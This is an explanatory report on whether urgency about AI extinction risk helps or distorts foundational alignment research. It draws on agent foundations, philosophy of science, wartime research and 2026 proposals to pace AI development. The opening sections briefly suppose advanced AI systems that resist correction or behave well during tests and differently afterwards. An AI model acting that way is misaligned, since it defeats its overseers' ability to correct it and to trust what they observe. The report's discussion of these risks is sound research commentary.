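# Does urgency help or distort foundational research on AI alignment?

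## What urgency and foundational theory mean in alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users want. Developers train a modern AI system, in part by rewarding outputs that people or other programs rate highly, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. A system can earn high ratings in training without acquiring the aims its developers intended. In a weak system, this mismatch is a correctable nuisance. Many alignment researchers expect that a system far more capable than its makers could resist correction, and some believe that advanced AI may kill everyone. In this report, "extinction concern" means that last belief when it is a person's reason for doing research.

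Concern about extinction often comes with a sense that time is short, and it has brought people into alignment research who would otherwise have done something else. People disagree about whether this urgency helps or harms the slower part of the work, which is finding out what a machine's goals are, when it has any, and what would justify relying on them.

### Foundational theory, with an example

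Foundational alignment theory is work on the basic concepts and principles that would explain when people can rely on an AI system's goals and behaviour. For example, suppose an agent (a person, a company or a program) wants to build a successor that will pursue the same goals but reason better. How could the agent come to trust it?

Checking the successor's decisions one by one will not work. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares pointed out that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit behind much of the early work of this kind.) The agent has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. People already reason this way about machines. The essay *Vingean reflection*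 gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win.

A general version of that argument is hard to find. Standard decision theory is little help because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could work out its successor's moves in advance, so it would not need to trust its successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes two ways in which more realistic attempts fail.

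Take an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic, that the action is good, and let its successor work the same way. The agent cannot foresee which proofs the successor will find. To approve of the successor in advance it needs a blanket assurance that, for any statement $P$, if the system proves $P$ then $P$ is true. Write $\Box P$ for "the system proves $P$", and the assurance becomes $\Box P \to P$. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

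$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P,$$

which means that a system able to prove the assurance for some $P$ can already prove $P$ itself. If it could prove the assurance for every $P$, it would prove every statement, false ones included, and its proofs would be worthless. This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by trusting its future selves without any reason, but then it runs into the procrastination paradox: it leaves a task for tomorrow, tomorrow's self does the same, and the task never gets done.

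Fallenstein and Soares used formal proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone. Abram Demski has since moved to a different model. His page at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, describes two idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims they cannot yet prove. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents AI progress, and the task is to say when the first should trust the second.

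### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

The successor problem belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents and their reasoning, goals and decisions. Researchers in this field seldom claim that a particular theorem would prevent a particular accident. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while thinking in the wrong basic concepts. They say they do not picture future systems causing trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals".

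Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built by known methods, without first finding a new theory of intelligence. Its researchers work with existing systems, now mainly large language models, by changing how they are trained, monitoring their behaviour or studying their internal workings. Supporters argue that dangerous AI may well be built with these methods, without a conceptual breakthrough, and that researchers can already run experiments on them. Sceptics from agent foundations reply that a fix found by trial and error on today's systems gives little assurance about a system clever enough to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

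The prosaic side is much larger. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* loosely counts more than 500 full-time equivalents working on adjusting existing models by optimising their output. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* reports that a project on trust he ran in spring 2025 had four mentees.

Foundational theory includes more than agent foundations, and some of it starts from the same systems that prosaic researchers study. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists open questions about how training shapes a neural network. One is whether a mathematical model of training could predict how sensitive the finished system is to particular pieces of training data. Another is which design choices make a system more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively. Both questions come from current engineering, but a good answer to either would be a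 general principle.

### What goes into urgency

Urgency is the belief that a problem matters greatly and that someone must solve it before a known or feared deadline. It is one source of mission pressure, a broader term for pressure on research to serve a practical goal outside research. This pressure can come through funding, orders, deadlines or the researcher's own sense of duty. People usually contrast urgency and mission pressure with intrinsic curiosity, the desire to understand something for its own sake.

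In everyday use, "urgency" also covers several things that tend to accompany it, and these may have different effects.

Importance is a reason to choose a problem, but not to hurry. A deadline adds that reason and rules out any line of work that would take too long to produce results. Unimportant work can have a deadline too, such as a conference's submission date. Fear is a state of mind, and two researchers who hold the same beliefs about the risk and the date can differ in how afraid they are. Competition makes the deadline depend on a rival's progress, which the researcher may not be able to see, and it gives each side a reason to hold results back. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Money attracts people and buys equipment, and it usually gives the funder some say over the research questions.

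In a historical case, several of these usually change at once. When the United States mobilised its scientists in the Second World War, their work became more important, more hurried, more frightening, more secret and far better funded within a couple of years, and they were competing with an enemy. If a branch of science then did well, any of these changes could have been the cause, and some may have hindered it while others helped. People at the time could already distinguish some of these changes. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk on American science policy, recounts that at the end of the war scientists wanted the government to keep funding research but have less control over its content.

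Any comparison with alignment depends on which parts of this mixture are present. A theorist who works alone on a small grant, publishes everything and expects catastrophe within ten years has the importance, the deadline and perhaps the fear, but almost none of the money or secrecy. If a wartime laboratory was productive because of its money, we can infer little about her prospects from its success.

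### Usefulness and understanding

Much of the suspicion of urgency comes from an older idea that practical aims and the search for understanding conflict. The best-known version is in *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. Bush wrote that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends. In Stokes's account, he also held that applied research drives out pure research wherever the two are mixed. If that were always true, foundational work would be unlikely to survive in a field as preoccupied with saving the world as alignment.

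Donald Stokes answered Bush in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). His main example was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand fermentation and disease at the most fundamental level so that he could deal with spoiled wine and milk, sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. On a line running from basic to applied research, Pasteur belongs at both ends, and putting him in the middle would suggest that he cared only moderately about understanding and use. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two separate questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a practical use in view.

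| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes left this cell without a name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison, on electric light) |

So usefulness and understanding can go together, which means Bush's law does not always hold. Stokes's work doesn't show how often they do, because he picked Pasteur for his success and his table sorts research by motive without recording results. Stokes also didn't rank the table's cells. According to *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, he never argued that everyone should aspire to work in Pasteur's.

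The table also leaves out urgency, since neither axis measures time. Pasteur had uses in view, but we can't tell from the classification what he would have done with two years to save the wine trade. Edison's case is more relevant. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd electrical effect, wrote it in his notebook and went on with the light bulb. Stokes, crediting the economist Nathan Rosenberg, remarks that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron had he stopped to think about the effect. The anecdote does not show whether he moved on because of the rush to market or just a lack of interest in theory.

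In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, Tsao names the empty cell after the physicist Enrico Fermi, with the atomic bomb as the example. This does not really fit Stokes's table, where the fourth cell holds research that seeks neither understanding nor use, because the bomb had a definite use. Tsao instead sorts research by direction: Fermi's kind turns existing knowledge into something useful, while Pasteur's starts from something useful and arrives at new knowledge. The distinction is worth keeping because an urgent project can succeed at its task while relying mostly on understanding that other people had built up.

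Agent foundations doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Demski and Garrabrant liken it to science, with most other alignment research closer to engineering, and say it works forward from curiosity and confusion instead of backward from what a system needs. They also say that curiosity is not their ultimate reason for choosing these problems, so the work belongs with Pasteur's in its final purpose. They still try to think more like Bohr day to day because, they argue, someone who looks at a problem only for its impact is more tempted to rely on shaky premises to get an early sense of closure. This danger is called premature closure, which means settling on an answer or a framework before examining the alternatives.

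### Help, distortion and the missing comparison

Urgency could help or harm foundational work in four respects, and it can help in one while harming another. It can affect how soon people reach a given piece of understanding. It also affects which questions they ask, since a deadline favours those likely to produce early results. It affects how reliable the answers are, because a hurried group may check less, or may check more if mistakes are deadly. And it changes who does the work. Urgency helps to the extent that it brings sound understanding sooner, or brings in people who can produce it. It distorts the research when it steers the questions, the standards of proof or the membership of the field away from what understanding requires, even if papers come out faster.

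According to the MATS page, Demski used to study rather esoteric questions in decision theory but has more recently put them aside to model something closer to what happens inside the leading AI companies. Someone who thinks the old questions were the deep ones could call that distortion. He could equally have found a better problem in the real world, as Pasteur did through his work with winemakers. The page doesn't give a deadline as the reason for the change, and even if it did, we would need to know what the old questions would have yielded to judge whether the deadline helped or distorted his research.

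Any verdict of this sort rests on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Bush made such a claim about his agency's wartime successes, which included radar and early computers. In a passage that The New Atlantis (2020) quotes, he said they were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from earlier basic research. If he was right, some of the credit that people give to wartime urgency belongs to the unhurried decades before it. But Bush had reason to stress the backlog, because it was his best argument for government support of basic science. His claim also leaves open how long the same knowledge would have gone unused in peacetime.

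In alignment the comparison is harder still, because urgency affects both how people work and whether they work in the field at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without extinction concern 20 people would work on foundational questions, each producing one unit of understanding a year. With it there are 100, but anxiety and haste cut each person's output to 0.4 units. The field then produces 40 units a year instead of 20. Someone who studied only the individuals would conclude that urgency does harm, even though it doubled the total. If each person's output fell to 0.1 units instead, the total would be 10, and urgency would have reduced the field's output too. Nobody has measured the real figures, and understanding may not be something that can be added up in units.

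Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Researchers can use theoretical arguments to work out how a deadline should change a sensible person's choice of research, given assumptions about how research produces benefits, but not to show that real people choose that way. Histories of wars, disease campaigns and Cold War funding record what real people did, but the ingredients of urgency occur together in these cases, so their effects are hard to separate. Statistical studies of science can cover thousands of papers or grants, though it is much easier to count papers than to tell whether anyone understood more. In psychological experiments, researchers can change one thing, such as a time limit, and hold the rest fixed, but the tasks last minutes or hours, while a theory may take a decade. Alignment's own research programmes are the most direct evidence, but they are also the youngest and have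 few finished results to judge. Data on who enters the field, who stays and who gets funding can help separate urgency's effects on researchers from selection effects, which are patterns caused by who joined or stayed in a group rather than by what happened to them there.

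## Theoretical arguments about how a deadline should change research

A deadline gives a researcher a reason to drop slow work. The strength of that reason depends on whether the quicker work would achieve its goal in time, and people who study science disagreed about that long before anyone worried about AI.

### Urgent problems and solvable ones

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the natural sciences solve problems efficiently partly because natural scientists write for each other and are unusually well insulated from the demands of everyday life. This lets them concentrate on problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Engineers, many doctors and most theologians often have to take on a problem because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve it. Social scientists, he wrote, also tend to defend their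 choice of topic, such as the causes of the business cycle, by saying that a solution would be socially important. Kuhn implied that natural scientists should be expected to solve problems faster than these groups.

He gave no figures, and the question is a little loaded. Scientists who can pick tractable problems will solve more of them, but the problem that somebody needs solved by a certain date may not be one they would pick. The argument still supports a warning that urgent problems may be unsolved because nobody has the tools to solve them.

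Kuhn was also describing mature fields, whose members share a paradigm (a common set of achievements, methods and standards) and so don't keep returning to first principles. Before a field has a paradigm, he wrote, competing schools question each other's foundations, and progress is hard to see except within a school. Alignment looks closer to this earlier stage, since researchers in agent foundations and in prosaic alignment disagree about what a solution would look like. The field may therefore not yet have the efficiency that Kuhn thought insulation protects.

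Kuhn's account of how paradigms change is more relevant. New frameworks usually start out weak. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler reworked it. Kuhn thought there would have been very few scientific revolutions if people had judged every new framework from the start by the problems it solved. A deadline gives people a reason to judge frameworks this way, which can lead to premature closure. But Kuhn also said that people who abandon a tradition only because a new idea appeals to them often turn out to have been misled. He thought science could tolerate their mistakes, and everyone else's rigidity, if it had a generation to make the change, but many alignment researchers don't think they have that long.

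### Planned science and free science

In the 1930s and 1940s the debate was about who should choose scientific problems. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1938) that hunger, disease, slavery and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought even evils that looked incurable might yield to a "serious and economically well-supported scientific drive". He wanted scientists to be conscious of this social purpose, but he did not picture them taking orders. He wrote that they already cooperated willingly, guided by honest advice.

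His side had a good deal of support. In January 1943 Britain's Association of Scientific Workers filled a large London hall, with many of the country's most distinguished scientists present, and resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself. Fehér attributes the movement partly to humanitarian arguments and partly to illusions about the success of planned science in the Soviet Union.

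The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was the movement's main opponent. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a group that must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone will fail because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a full set of copies is hardly better than having the best helper work alone. The fast method is to let everyone work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that each time somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it has made possible. If a single authority directs them instead, the group can do only what that person can think of.

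Polanyi's example already includes a hurry, so he is claiming that scientists should be left free to choose even when time is short. But the example helps his case by assuming that every piece counts towards the goal and that everyone can see whether a piece fits. If you needed only the top left corner by Friday, it would make sense to tell the helpers so. And in a field without agreed standards, the helpers would spend part of their time arguing over whether a piece fits.

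Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is also an argument against central direction, which is only one kind of mission pressure. A theorist who picks her own problem because she fears extinction is still choosing freely, as the helpers in the analogy do. Polanyi would probably have disapproved of her anyway, because he thought that guiding research towards any purpose "other than its own" deflects it. As evidence, he recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about possible technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people could not foresee that use so late, Einstein could not have aimed at it forty years earlier.

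That seems right about Einstein. But Polanyi also counts fifty years from the start of Einstein's work to that conversation, and says that a dozen or more other major discoveries had to come before the bomb was possible. This would encourage someone planning for a century, but for someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, it is closer to a reason to do something else. Polanyi accepts, in one sentence, that all scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in emergencies. He doesn't say how long an emergency can last before neglecting basic research begins to hurt the emergency work too.

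In his case for free basic research, Vannevar Bush claimed that wartime successes drew on a backlog of peacetime research. If so, his argument roughly implies that a field should build up basic knowledge before an emergency and apply it during one. This advice is not much use to a field that enters its emergency with little basic knowledge. If alignment researchers are missing basic concepts, they must either develop them under the deadline or manage without them.

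### Time-scale and the quality of the map

Anna Salamon, who was already working on AI risk in 2009, met people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she argues that whether this makes sense depends on two things.

One factor is the time-scale. Skipping sleep gets more done now but less later, which is sensible if the problem is due in five hours and foolish if it is due in a year. The other is how well people know what to do. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it may be worth working over-long hours at a mind-numbing job, because you know that paying will keep your home. When people lack that kind of knowledge, she thinks they should mostly avoid sacrificing their general abilities, which they build by reading widely, learning new skills and following their interests.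 Those abilities are more likely to help than whatever people would give them up for, even when the time-scale is short.

Salamon thought in 2022 that the period of highest risk might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She was much surer that people understood the situation poorly, and she based her conclusion mainly on that. She still supported "the obvious alignment experiments" where people knew what those were.

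Salamon argues that a poor understanding of the problem makes it hard to tell which theory is worth having. This complicates the case for responding with more foundational theory, much of which aims to improve that understanding. She favours broad competence over any particular research programme, including agent foundations.

Several readers objected in the comments. One, steven0461, asked how an extra hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair would do more good than an extra hour spent thinking about AI risk. The question is reasonable, because general abilities only help if someone eventually applies them, and a person can keep preparing until it is too late.

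Rob Bensinger liked the post but thought it was pushing readers from one extreme toward the other. He complained that posts against overwork often treat ordinary life and advanced AI as separate "magisteria" with their own rules, even though a parent who wants her children to go to college already has a reason to care whether AI kills them first. He added that many people need to hear roughly the opposite advice, that they are asking too little of themselves. Salamon replied that she was not looking for a balance point. She said that trading one thing off against another works when our understanding of the situation is good enough, and she did not think it was.

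Buck Shlegeris, who leads the alignment group Redwood Research, made the most direct case for haste, while stressing how unsure he was. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. It might be best for such a person to try working 60 hours and leave the field for good if they can't sustain it. His argument is more plausible if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for instance because many more people will soon join the field.

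In her reply, Salamon agreed that 60 hours would probably produce more if only one engineering project mattered and a person would be relevant to it for only a year or two. She denied that this was true of alignment, because nobody had a single project that was most of what mattered, and the work needed people who notice when what they are doing has stopped making sense. She also doubted that later work was worth so much less. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only about five years, maybe ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she did not think her part was negligible.

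Neither participant in this exchange had data on how long hours affect research, and the figures of 60 and 35 were only examples. Both would accept haste for a well-specified task with a near deadline. They disagree about how much of alignment consists of such tasks, and foundational research is the least like them.

### Why heading straight for the goal can fail

Salamon doesn't explain in detail why effort aimed at a badly mapped goal should go wrong rather than just slowly. Computer experiments in Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) supply one mechanism. The experiments used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Such an algorithm scores each network in a population, lets the best ones reproduce with random changes, and repeats. The usual score is progress towards the objective, measured here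 by how close the robot finishes to the goal.

Novelty search keeps the rest of the algorithm and replaces the score:

1. Run each robot and record where it finishes.
2. Compare this point with the finishing points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among those points,

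$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $x$ is the robot's finishing point and $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour.

4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold, then breed from the highest scorers.

A robot does well by ending up somewhere few others have been. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only so that it can stop when one has.

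| Maze | Novelty search | Search by distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

In the medium maze both methods always succeeded, but the search by distance needed about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274). In the hard maze it did no better than random selection, because the score rewards robots for entering dead ends that lead close to the goal, while the real route begins by leading away. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found the same pattern in an even more deceptive maze, which novelty search solved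 in 48 of 100 runs and objective search in none.

Urgent research could have a similar problem. If a field rewards results that look close to safe AI, but safe AI depends on solving something that looks irrelevant, such as a puzzle about self-trusting proofs, the reward would draw people away from the puzzle. Stanley goes further in workshop slides, calling the story "universal" and saying that stepping stones almost never resemble the final product.

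The bottom row of the table is the main reason to doubt this. When two walls were removed, a robot could score as novel by moving to a slightly different patch of empty space, and novelty search did not do significantly better than the direct method. The enclosed maze had limited the ways to be novel, so most of them taught the robot something about getting around walls. Research has far fewer such constraints, so researchers could keep producing original ideas about minds and decisions that have nothing to do with whether an AI system is safe.

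Novelty search also depended on a sensible choice of what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, so that two robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. A scientist's sense of which questions are interesting may guide this choice in research, but then success depends partly on good taste and less on novelty alone. Trials in the maze also take few resources. Novelty search needed about 35,000 of them on average in the hard maze, and the program could detect immediately when a robot had reached the goal. Alignment researchers get far fewer attempts and have no agreed test for success.

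The mazes show that pursuing a goal directly can work worse than ignoring it, which is worth knowing because it sounds absurd. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in science. A researcher who cares about the goal doesn't have to act like a search that follows the distance score. She can recognize that an approach is blocked and try another, provided she thinks she has time.

### A simple model of the choice

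Much of the disagreement so far is about quantities. The following model makes them explicit, using invented numbers for illustration only.

A group has $T$ years until the deadline. It can do direct work, which succeeds at a constant rate of $a$ per year. Or it can spend $s$ years on foundations, with no chance of success in that time, and afterwards work at a higher rate $b$. The chances of success by the deadline are

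$$P_{\text{direct}}=1-e^{-aT},\qquad P_{\text{foundations}}=1-e^{-b(T-s)},$$

with the second chance equal to zero if $T$ is less than $s$. If $b$ is greater than $a$, foundations are the better choice when

$$T>\frac{bs}{b-a}.$$

If $a=0.05$, $b=0.3$ and $s=6$, the theory takes six years and then makes the group six times as effective. Working on foundations first gives the better chance of success when the deadline is beyond a threshold of 7.2 years. With five years left, direct work has a 22% chance and foundations have no chance. With fifteen years left, direct work has a 53% chance and foundations have a 93% chance.

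Real researchers do not know their deadline. If five and fifteen years are equally likely, direct work succeeds 37% of the time and foundations 47%, so the group should choose foundations even though there is an even chance that they will be useless. It should switch to direct work only if the shorter deadline is more than about 65% likely. Preparing for five years when there are fifteen lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points, while preparing for fifteen when there are five lowers it by 22. With these numbers, wrongly assuming the short deadline is the worse mistake, though other numbers would reverse this.

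The model so far assumes that the theory is worthless until it is complete and that the group can do only one thing at a time. Changing these assumptions changes the answer substantially.

| Strategy | 5 years | 15 years | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work only | 22% | 53% | 37% |
| Foundations first | 0% | 93% | 47% |
| Foundations first, partial theory useful | 46% | 97% | 72% |
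| Effort split equally | 12% | 70% | 41% |
| Effort split equally, with diminishing returns | 18% | 92% | 55% |

In the third row, the success rate climbs steadily from zero to $b$ over the six years as the theory grows. The threshold falls from 7.2 years to two, so foundational work is the better choice even with the short deadline. Assuming steady growth is generous to foundational work, since half a theory can be useless or can mislead people who rely on it. But the result shows that the choice depends heavily on whether theorists produce usable results along the way. A theorist under a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer problems that yield such results.

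In the fourth row, half the group does each kind of work at half the whole group's speed, so the theory takes twelve years. When the deadline is uncertain, this is worse than putting everyone on foundations. In the fifth row, each half instead does four-fifths of what the whole group would do, which might happen if the best ideas in each area need only a few people. Splitting the group then beats both pure strategies in the first two rows when the two deadlines are equally likely. A large field probably has diminishing returns of this kind, which is an argument for keeping some theorists at work even if most people in the field expect a short deadline.

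People who agree on $T$ can still disagree about what to do. A sceptic from agent foundations who distrusts trial and error sets $a$ close to zero, which lowers the threshold to about six years. Someone who thinks existing methods are going well might set $a$ at 0.15, which raises it to twelve. The decision also depends on how likely the theory is to succeed. A foundational programme that might fail completely needs at least a 57% chance of success to beat direct work over fifteen years, and about 80% if the deadline is equally likely to be five years or fifteen. Nobody can estimate that chance with any confidence for a programme like agent foundations.

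### Moving the deadline

These arguments treat the deadline $T$ as fixed. But for alignment, the deadline depends partly on the people building AI, and by late 2026 some of them were proposing to postpone it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

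In November, Amodei (2026) added details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

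Sixty to ninety days is about 3 or 4% of the six years that foundations take in the example. But the wait would apply to one model after another, so the delays could add up. Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the total effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. His median estimate is that the rule would delay AI taking over all AI research by about two months, and nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide ranges around both figures.

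In the model, adding the longest of these delays, five months, to a five-year deadline still leaves foundations with no chance and raises direct work's chance from 22% to 24%. With a fifteen-year deadline, foundations gain less than one point. But with a seven-year deadline, foundations rise from 26% to 35% and overtake direct work, which rises only from 30% to 31%. A short delay can therefore matter quite a lot to foundational research, but only if the theory would have been nearly ready by the original deadline.

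Anthropic has promised to try a much shorter wait of 14 days for each model that advances the frontier. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland views it more favorably as practice, but he expects it to delay his two milestones by only about two and four weeks respectively, even if Anthropic kept it up throughout.

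Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. In the model, moving the deadline from five years to ten raises direct work from 22% to 39% and foundations from 0% to 70%, so people who believe in foundational theory have the most to gain from a long delay. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and its benefits would be delayed. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

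A waiting period might also shorten $s$. As Amodei words it, the rule covers only using a new model to make future models more capable, so developers could use that model for alignment research, including theory, during the wait. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this sort of help "nebulous". Even taking them into account, he does not think that researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system.

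## Wartime research: sequential analysis, information theory, radar and the atomic bomb

In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald found the central result of sequential analysis, a new statistical theory, in two days, after the American military asked how to waste less ammunition on tests. Other researchers also added to basic knowledge while working on urgent military problems during the Second World War, but how much of this was due to the urgency varies a lot from case to case.

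### Wald and the ammunition tests

Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, part of Vannevar Bush's wartime research organisation. The group began in 1942, when the mathematician Warren Weaver wanted help with theories of air combat. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that the Columbia statistician Harold Hotelling referred Weaver to two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz. Wallis became the group's director of research and described its work in a 1980 memoir, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes at length.

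Testers fixed the number of rounds in advance, so a test of new ordnance could take thousands. A Navy officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could often see much sooner that a new shell was far better or far worse than hoped. The officer asked for a mechanical rule for when to stop.

Wallis discussed this with the economist Milton Friedman, who joined the group in 1943. They realised that a test designed to stop early could save rounds on average, even if it was slightly worse than the standard test over a full sample. They made some progress, but Wallis suspected that the mathematics was beyond them, and they thought the idea might matter to the war. On a walk home, Friedman said the idea could well be bigger than any either of them would have again. They still decided to give it to someone better qualified, knowing they might get no credit.

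Wald's time was so valuable that they needed permission to talk to him. He was unenthusiastic when they met. He phoned the next day to say that the idea made sense but that he expected such tests to be less powerful (worse at detecting a real difference) than existing ones. The day after, he phoned again to say that the tests were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every observation. Suppose the Navy fires a new shell and an old one in pairs and records which does better. If the new shell is no improvement, it wins half the pairs. If it is a worthwhile improvement, it wins 70%. After $n$ pairs with results $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the tester calculates

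$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of a result if the new shell is no better and $p_1$ is its probability if the shell is better. The ratio therefore measures how strongly the results so far favour the new shell. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of adopting a shell that is no better, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of rejecting one that is. To a good approximation, the rule is:

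1. Adopt the new shell if $\Lambda_n$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$.
2. Reject it if $\Lambda_n$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.
3. Otherwise, fire another pair.

With both error rates set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each win for the new shell multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each loss multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Nine straight wins or six straight losses are enough to end the test. A fixed-sample test needs about 67 pairs to be equally reliable. The sequential test needs about half as many on average if either hypothesis is true, though it sometimes needs more than 67. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates can need fewer observations on average in those two cases.

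Wald was quick partly because others had already done much of the work. Ghosh (1992), in *Introduction to Wald (1945) Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, says that probability theory and statistical inference matured in 1933, when Andrey Kolmogorov published his axioms of probability and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published their theory of hypothesis testing. Neyman and Pearson had defined what makes one test better than another, which gave Wald a standard for judging his own. They had also shown that the best fixed-sample tests use the same kind of ratio as Wald's test.

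The question arose from the war, though someone might soon have asked it in peacetime, since any factory that destroys goods to test them has a reason to. But the urgency also affected who worked on the problem. Wallis and Friedman might have kept such a promising idea for themselves if speed had mattered less.

The main drawback here was the delay in sharing the result. Wald wrote up the theory in a report of September 1943, but other statisticians had to wait until he published *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), which a government catalogue lists with the note "No longer restricted". His book followed in 1947. Medlin, Dennis and colleagues reviewed the method for the US Defense Department and found that even recent defence testing had underused it.

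### Shannon's theory of information

Claude Shannon had chosen his research question before the war. In February 1939, while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote to Bush, his mentor there, that he had been working "off and on" on the fundamental properties of systems for sending messages. Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, traces this interest to a 1928 paper by Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Hartley measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. By this measure, a telegram of twenty characters carries twice as much information as one of ten.

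Hartley ignored noise on the line, and he ignored the fact that some messages are likelier than others. Shannon dealt with both. His measure of the information in a source, which he called entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of message $i$. A fair coin produces one bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten produces only 0.47 bits, because the receiver could usually have guessed the result, so a good code can record a long run of tosses in about half the space. In 1948 Shannon published the full theory, including a proof that people can send messages over a noisy channel with as few errors as they like, as long as they stay below a certain rate.

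In an interview with the engineer Price (1984) about the origins of information theory, Shannon said he began to treat information as a random process in 1940. He dated his first results on efficient coding to 1940 and 1941, when he was on a fellowship at Princeton. He joined Bell Labs in the summer of 1941 and spent much of the war on two other subjects.

One wartime problem was aiming anti-aircraft guns, which required predicting where a plane would be from inaccurate tracking data. Shannon and his colleagues pointed out an "obvious analogy" with separating a signal from noise on a telephone line. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already treated the problem statistically, and Shannon later acknowledged Wiener's influence on his information theory. Shannon's group finished its improved method near the end of the war, too late for it to be used in the Bell Labs systems sent to the battlefield.

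Shannon's other subject was cryptography, and his work included checking the encryption of a secret telephone link between Washington and London. A codebreaker and a receiver on a noisy line have similar problems, because each must recover an original message from a distorted version. In *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (1945), a confidential report, Shannon defined equivocation, a measure of how uncertain the codebreaker remains about the message. In 1948 he used the same measure for the uncertainty that noise leaves in a received signal.

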